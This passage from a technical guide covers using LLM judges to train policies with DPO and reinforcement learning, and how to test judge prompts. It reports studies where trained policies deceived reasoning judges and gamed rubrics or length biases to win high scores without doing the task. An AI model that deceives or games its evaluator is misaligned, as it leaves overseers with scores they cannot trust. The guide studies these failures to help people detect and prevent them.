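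The starting model also matters. In the earlier example of a judge that picks the longer of two equally good answers 65 percent of the time, one full round with a $\beta$ of 0.5 leads the policy to write the long version 78 percent of the time. If each later round starts from the previous round's policy and the judge's bias stays the same, the figure rises to 92 percent after the second round and 98 percent after the third. If every round restarts from the original model, it stays at 78 percent.

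Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern without a quality judge in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a small model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, then repeatedly ran DPO with the newest model's answers as chosen and the original model's as rejected. The trait reliably grew, sometimes to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous round's model, but mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the original. Restarting also did better in the simulations with reward models, although it limits how far the policy can improve.

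### Training against judges that reason

In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether a reasoning judge prevents over-optimisation. The Qwen3 judges described earlier had learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's scores, some without reasoning and others by imitating its reasoning first.

The researchers used these judges to train three policies, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning. Both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b then scored the policies' answers to new requests.

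Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. The scores gpt-oss-120b gave them rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even the 14B judge did not prevent it. An explicit penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent the fall either.

Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges scored highly with both their own judge and gpt-oss-120b, so by the usual test there was no over-optimisation. The gpt-oss-120b scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, which suggested that the policies had found a new way to raise their scores. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies were deceiving the judge instead of doing the task. The Llama policy trained with the 4B judge did this consistently in the 100 examples they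 inspected.

The same Llama policy scored 89.6 percent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4 percent and DeepSeek-R1 89.2. The benchmark compares answers in pairs, while the training judge had scored them one at a time, so the deception also worked on a different judge model and a different form of judging. It worked less well on the benchmark's hard prompts, where the policy scored 39.1 percent, and the two Qwen policies did not reach the same level. But a Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge also gave deceptive answers and scored close to o3 on both parts, with 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts.

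The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b did not predict these outcomes. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Policies' later scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | High |
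| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | High |

The two 4B judges differ by less than a point, but only the one that had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning produced policies that gpt-oss-120b scored highly. Longer reasoning also led to higher scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising a judge's reasoning may matter more than supervising its verdicts. However, high scores did not mean good answers for the policies they inspected. The small judges may have picked up some of gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses by imitating it, so a policy that learned to deceive a small judge could also deceive gpt-oss-120b.

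### Rubrics and revised prompts

Giving the non-reasoning 14B judge better criteria did not solve the problem. Rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request raised the judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 41.7 to 60.9 before any fine-tuning, and still added about two points after it. But policies trained with this judge still got high scores from it and low ones from gpt-oss-120b, as they had without rubrics.

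The researchers also tried to make gpt-oss-120b recognise the deceptive answers. They had seen similar ones in early trials, so the original judge prompt already contained a rule and formatting safeguards against them. They then changed the prompt's format, content and structure to target the deception, and added rules to the higher-priority system prompt. The prompt explicitly ruled out these answers, but the judge still failed to apply the rule.

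In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate errors in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric itself. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o mini or gpt-oss-120b to check answers against the rubrics. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

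With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. On the medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65 percent later. The judge often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or did not state the required point. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the panel rejected 15 to 21 percent, and the share did not grow.

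But even with the stronger judge, the rubrics left out too much. Judges that used them preferred the trained policy's answers, while judges without them preferred the original model's. After training, the answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, but it fits the earlier checklist experiments, in which some policies learned to write an overview that touched on many items.

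### A test with online DPO

All these experiments with rubrics and reasoning judges used reinforcement learning. The nearest equivalent with DPO is in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). A policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge compared them in both orders, and online DPO trained the policy on the result before it wrote the next stories. The main runs lasted about 460 steps.

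The gold evaluator was a 32B Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of LitBench stories. It matched Reddit voters' preferences on 79 percent of other pairs. The researchers used its labels to train smaller judges, some to reason before giving a verdict and others to give only the verdict.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size. Yet policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak under the gold evaluator in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, a win rate of about 67 percent on the usual scale. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with verdict-only judges. In a separate test, training with a reasoning judge that was 79.2 percent accurate produced a better policy than training with a later version that was 82.3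 percent accurate.

These results seem to contradict Liu and colleagues' March study, but two differences may explain the conflict. First, the reasoning judges in the DPO experiment were trained with reinforcement learning alone, like the reasoning judges that failed in the March study. Second, the studies used different kinds of evaluator, and in each the most successful judges worked like the evaluator. In the March study, the evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, which reasons, and the successful judges had imitated its reasoning. In the DPO experiment, the 32B evaluator gave only a verdict, as did the most successful judges. Both studies may therefore measure similarity to the evaluator as well as quality.

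Raychev and colleagues raise a version of this possibility. They had a larger Qwen3 model compare the best policies from two of the settings, and it preferred those trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to an even split to confirm the lead. In one of the two settings, 94 percent of the stories by the policy trained with the verdict-only judge began with the same line. A reader would notice the repetition after a few stories, but an evaluator that sees one pair at a time can't.

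The smallest $\beta$ tested, 0.002, allows the most drift and gave the highest gold ratings, so drift was not always harmful here. One possible reason is that the judge kept labelling the policy's current answers, whereas stored labels cover only old ones.

### What carries over to DPO with a judge

The sudden rise in the March experiment depended on feedback, in which training makes a winning kind of answer more common and so produces more examples of it for the next round. Suppose one in 100,000 of a policy's answers is deceptive in a way that always wins. A developer who samples four answers to each of 50,000 requests would expect about two such answers, too few to teach the policy much in one round of DPO. But if every round multiplied the odds of such an answer by ten, it would make up about 1 percent of answers after three rounds and half of them after five. Reinforcement learning repeats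 this cycle at every step, and by step 700 the judge in the March experiment had scored more than 700,000 answers.

A single round of DPO on the starting model's own answers is therefore unlikely to produce elaborate deception. The larger risk is a common bias in the judge, such as a preference for longer answers, because it affects thousands of pairs. Deception is more likely if some of the stored answers come from a model that has already trained against a judge, since they may contain whatever that model learned in that training.

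Repeated rounds of DPO fall between these cases. The risk grows with each round because training has another chance to reinforce rare answers that the judge overrates, and a judge prompt that worked in the first round hasn't been tested on the answers the policy produces in the fourth. But nobody has shown that a few rounds lead to the kind of deception seen in the March experiment, and Raychev and colleagues report repetitive stories but no deceptive ones.

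The evaluation problem remains however many rounds there are. In the March experiment, GPT-4.1 gave high marks even though, unlike gpt-oss-120b, it had played no part in the training. However, both models come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses. A panel of models from several companies reduces this risk, but it can still reward the wrong thing if it uses the same rubric as the training judge. The researchers found the deception only by reading the answers.

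## How can a judge prompt be tested before it is used?

A developer can compare the judge's verdicts with human labels on a few hundred pairs of the policy's own answers, holding back some of those labels until the prompt is final. This test reveals large faults, such as a strong length bias, but it can't detect a difference of two or three points between prompts. It also can't show whether training on the judge's verdicts will produce a better policy, which requires a small DPO run and people to compare the results.

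### A test on the policy's own answers

The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose requests at random from those the pipeline will use, and have the policy write two answers to each.
2. Have people pick the better answer without seeing the judge's verdict. Give some of the pairs, say 100, to a second person as well.
3. Split the labelled pairs at random into a development set and a held-back set.
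4. Run the judge on the development set with the answers in both orders. Record how many pairs get conflicting verdicts and how often the remaining verdicts match the human labels.
5. Compare the judge's agreement with the agreement between two people, and sort its errors by length and topic.
6. Revise the prompt and repeat steps 4 and 5.
7. Run the final prompt once on the held-back set, and report that result.

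*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives similar advice for developers who use a judge to evaluate models. They should tune the judge on data that does not overlap with the human-labelled study data, randomly choose which items people label, and check a revised judge on held-out items.

The test pairs should come from the policy because a judge's errors depend on the answers it compares. A judge that easily tells a strong model's answer from a weak one's may do much worse on two answers from the same model. Sampling the pairs before the pipeline filters them also helps, because the developer can then apply any filter to the same labelled pairs and see how many survive and how many of those have the right label.

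A very short prompt with no criteria is a useful baseline. Roy and colleagues used preference data to improve their rubrics, but one of the improved rubrics did worse than no rubric when the judge was Qwen3 32B, the smallest of three judges.

### What 200 pairs can show

If the judge agrees with people on a share $p$ of $n$ pairs, the 95 percent interval for its true agreement is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

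With 200 pairs and 75 percent agreement, the standard error is 0.031 and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 69 to 81 percent. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many pairs, so 800 pairs would narrow it to about 72 to 78 percent.

Running two prompts on the same pairs gives a more precise comparison, because only the pairs on which their verdicts differ affect the result. Suppose prompt A matches 150 of the 200 labels and prompt B matches 156. Their verdicts differ on 20 pairs, of which B gets 13 right and A gets 7. B leads by 3 points, but the interval for that lead runs from −1.4 to +7.4 points, so A could still be the better prompt. The developer would need about 870 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 3-point lead.

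If a developer tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is likely to be inflated by luck. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and any two of them give different verdicts on a tenth of the pairs. On 200 pairs, the best of the ten will score on average about 2.4 points above its true agreement. Testing the chosen prompt on the held-back set corrects for this, but only if the developer uses that set once. If the developer checks it after each revision and chooses prompts by the results, those scores will be inflated too.

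*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) criticises the usual practice of reporting an agreement figure to justify replacing human ratings. It recommends deciding in advance how small a difference a study must detect, and setting the number of human ratings accordingly. It also recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of items on which the judge predicts them poorly. A developer who does this has to weight each kind of item back to its normal share before calculating overall agreement.

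### Reading the errors

Agreement between two people gives a sense of how hard the pairs are, although a judge can agree with a person more than two people agree with each other. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether language models hold their position when a user attacks it, measured both kinds of agreement on 30 items. Cohen's kappa was 0.395 between two people and between 0.405 and 0.469 for the judge and a person. The paper concludes that the errors come mainly from ambiguous cases, not a systematic fault in the judge. But with so few items, a kappa can easily be off by 0.3. Similar agreement also can't rule out a systematic fault, because two people may disagree in no particular direction while the judge always errs towards the longer answer.

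Sorting the errors by length can reveal this. Suppose the judge's 75 percent agreement on 200 pairs breaks down as follows:

| Answer that people preferred | Pairs | Judge agreed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer one | 120 | 105 | 88% |
| The shorter one | 80 | 45 | 56% |

The gap is 31 points, with an interval from 19 to 44. So a sample too small to distinguish two similar prompts can still reveal a length bias this large, which would do more harm in DPO than a few extra random errors.

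Breaking the errors down by topic gives less precise figures. With ten topics and 20 pairs in each, a 75 percent figure for one topic could be off by 19 points, and one or two topics will look bad by chance. The breakdown is mainly useful for deciding which errors to read first.

Only some disagreements between the judge and the human grader call for rewording the prompt. If the prompt doesn't cover the case, a new sentence can help. But the person may have made a mistake or changed their standard while grading. If the prompt is clear and the judge misapplied it, a different judge may be needed.

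Some apparent errors are due to chance. When Roy and colleagues repeatedly ran a judge on UltraFeedback pairs it had got wrong, about 60 percent of the verdicts became correct with no change to the rubric. They therefore took the majority of five verdicts for each pair. A developer who rewrites a prompt because of an error in a single run may be fixing an error that would have disappeared in the next run.

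The labelled pairs can also help correct some results without changing the prompt. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human labels to estimate a judge's error rates, then adjusts the judge's estimate of how often a model is right. This corrects an average but doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong, so it can't fix individual DPO labels.

### What RewardBench 2 measures

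Public benchmarks are a quick way to rule out weak judges. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, collected 1,865 requests, most of them unpublished messages from real users of chatbots. In five of the six categories, each request has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 percent. The categories are:

- factual accuracy
- precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u"
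- maths
- safety, including when to refuse
- focus, where the wrong answers respond to a slightly altered request
- ties, with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where a judge should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another

The labels mostly record whether an answer is correct, not which answer people liked. Programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions, language models checked the facts, and people verified the maths and safety items. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a judge prompt captures a company's preferred tone or how much detail its users want. It may also reflect the length shortcut that Mukherjee and Sitaram found in their RewardBench 2 pairs.

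Overall scores can hide large differences between categories. Together AI, a company that hosts models, gave four judges the same general prompt and ran 297 RewardBench 2 comparisons in both orders (*Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2*, 2026).

| Judge | Correct answer won | Wrong answer won | Tie | Correct when ties are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 186 | 63 | 48 | 75% |
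| GPT-5.2 | 183 | 43 | 71 | 81% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 172 | 57 | 68 | 75% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 149 | 54 | 94 | 73% |

When ties count as failures, Qwen3 led GPT-5.2 by 62.6 to 61.6 percent, a difference of three comparisons. A DPO pipeline drops ties, so GPT-5.2 would give it fewer but more accurate labels than Qwen3. Both differences could be due to chance, but they show why a developer should record the share of pairs that are kept and, separately, the accuracy of their labels.

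The judges averaged 91 percent on safety and 10 percent on focus. Together AI attributes the low focus score to quality being subjective, but the wrong answers in that category answer a different request from the one given. In tests by Malik and colleagues, which used different prompts and had the model pick the correct answer from four, Claude Opus 4 was right on 86 percent of the focus items. The prompt or the test set-up is therefore a more likely cause of the low score than subjectivity.

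### Why a high score may not transfer

Malik and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark scores of learned reward models predict practical results. The scores predicted results well for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87.

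Training results were much harder to predict. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark led to similarly good policies, but some of the highest-scoring ones did not improve the policy at all. These had started from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different kinds of requests. Malik and colleagues call a good score necessary but not sufficient for strong training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier found that, among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the first RewardBench went with worse results after training.

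In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained each of four small policies with 13 reward models. Even when they measured a reward model's accuracy on the training requests themselves, the rank correlation between that accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the improvement markedly less well.

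Their explanation is that some errors affect training more than others. An error about an answer the policy almost never writes has little effect. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help, because it stops the policy from settling on that answer. A high score for a bad answer does harm. Ordinary accuracy counts all of these errors equally.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this difference between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the trained policy the "proxy gap". Its size is less clear for prompted judges and DPO, because both training experiments used reinforcement learning with learned reward models. Shang and colleagues also used another reward model as the standard of quality. But their finding about training requests supports testing a judge on the policy's own answers, since the judge will label those answers.

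### Testing the criteria separately

A rubric can predict human labels on ordinary answers and still give high scores to unusual bad ones. PReMISE, the framework from Roy and colleagues, therefore tests a rubric in four ways:

- For structure, three models vote on whether each criterion covers a single behaviour, is free of contradictions, has a clear scope, and gives the judge something concrete to check in the answer.
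- For reliability, three judges score the same pairs, one judge repeats its verdicts five times, and the same judge also scores the pairs under five paraphrases of each criterion.
- For preference fit, a judge uses the rubric to predict human or other existing labels on new pairs.
- For robustness, one model writes answers meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. The judge scores them from 0 to 10, and another model, which doesn't see the scores, decides whether they really violate it. The fool rate is the share of attempts that score at least 7 and do violate the purpose.

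The results are averages over four preference data sets. Agreement between judges is Krippendorff's alpha.

| Rubric | Agreement between judges | Accuracy on preference labels | Fool rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 0.558 | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| PReMISE, first version | 0.531 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| PReMISE, criteria reselected | 0.499 | 68.6% | 43.2% |
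| PReMISE, criteria rewritten | 0.519 | 64.9% | 36.0% |

Judges agreed much more under the Inverse Constitutional AI rubric than under Auto-Rubric, but the first rubric's fool rate was 22 points higher. Judges can agree and still be wrong, as Han and Kim's experiment also suggested, because they can misread a criterion in the same way. AgentEval shows that high agreement doesn't always come with a high fool rate, so a developer has to measure both.

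The accuracy column would not have revealed the problem. These two rubrics differ by only 1.2 points in accuracy, a gap that a test on a few hundred pairs would probably miss.

Each of the two repairs mainly improved what it was designed to improve. Reselecting the criteria, the repair described earlier, raised accuracy but lowered the fool rate by only 3.2 points. For the other repair, a model looked at where criteria had failed and rewrote them, for example to state when a criterion applies or what must not earn credit. A program accepted a rewrite only if the fool rate fell and the judges still agreed about as well as before. The rewrites lowered the fool rate by 10.4 points but left accuracy unchanged.

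The fool rates are approximate. Human checkers confirmed 72.7 percent of the answers that the verifying model had flagged, and a stronger attacker might find more weaknesses. Roy and colleagues also did not train policies with the repaired rubrics, so it remains open whether a lower fool rate leads to a better policy.

Every revision of the judge prompt needs a new test on the pipeline's own data. The 2026 paper *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that revised criteria can keep their agreement on a benchmark but lose agreement on other data, and that models trained on the resulting labels can inherit this shift.

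### Accurate verdicts and useful labels

Even a test on the right data may pick the wrong prompt if it measures only accuracy. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, policies did better in 10 of 16 comparisons when the judge rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false. The two judges behaved differently, however:

| Judge | Effect of ratings on the judge's accuracy | Comparisons in which ratings gave the better policy |
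|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Rose in three of four settings | 3 of 8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Fell in all four settings | 7 of 8 |

Using ratings thus made gpt-oss-20b a less accurate judge but trained a better policy, probably because ratings leave fewer ties. Suppose two answers both mention a drug's side effects, one in detail and the other in passing. If the judge marks both as true, the policy learns nothing from the difference. Ratings of 9 and 6 let it learn from that difference, even if an ideal judge would have given 8 and 4.

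The evidence has several weaknesses. Ratings would win at least 10 of 16 independent comparisons 23 percent of the time even if the two formats were equally good, so the result for gpt-oss-20b is more convincing than the total. Accuracy is also measured slightly differently for each format, because a rating that is one point off still counts as 90 percent correct. No people were involved, since three stronger models supplied the correct verdicts and gpt-oss-120b graded the policies. In a smaller check with a 7B policy, ratings did better on three of four tests.

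A less accurate judge was sometimes also less useful. When the judge assessed all criteria in one call instead of one at a time, its accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, and the policies did better in only 6 of 16 comparisons. The smaller judge also marked more criteria as met, especially those early in the list. A developer who plans to use a single call to save money should therefore test the prompt with a single call too.

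All of these policies were trained with reinforcement learning, and nobody has measured whether the extra usable pairs in DPO would make up for a loss in accuracy.

### A small DPO run judged by people

The fullest test is to train a policy on the judge's labels, then have people compare its answers to new requests with the starting model's to see whether it has improved. They see the answers in random order and aren't told which model wrote which. The training run can be small. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, saw a clear change after DPO on 3,964 pairs.

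The number of comparisons again limits what the test can show. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 5 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true win rate of 55 percent, the developer needs about 780 comparisons. Lee and colleagues estimated a cost of $0.67 per comparison for short summaries. At that rate, the test would cost about $525, and longer answers would cost more.

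This test is useful for choosing between very different options, such as a general prompt and a rubric for each request. If two prompts produce different labels on only 5 percent of the pairs, the trained policies may be so similar that people can't tell them apart. Training results also vary by chance, so a developer comparing two prompts should train more than one policy with each.

The developer should also record the average answer length before and after training, and read about a hundred of the new answers in a row to catch repetition that doesn't show up in single comparisons.
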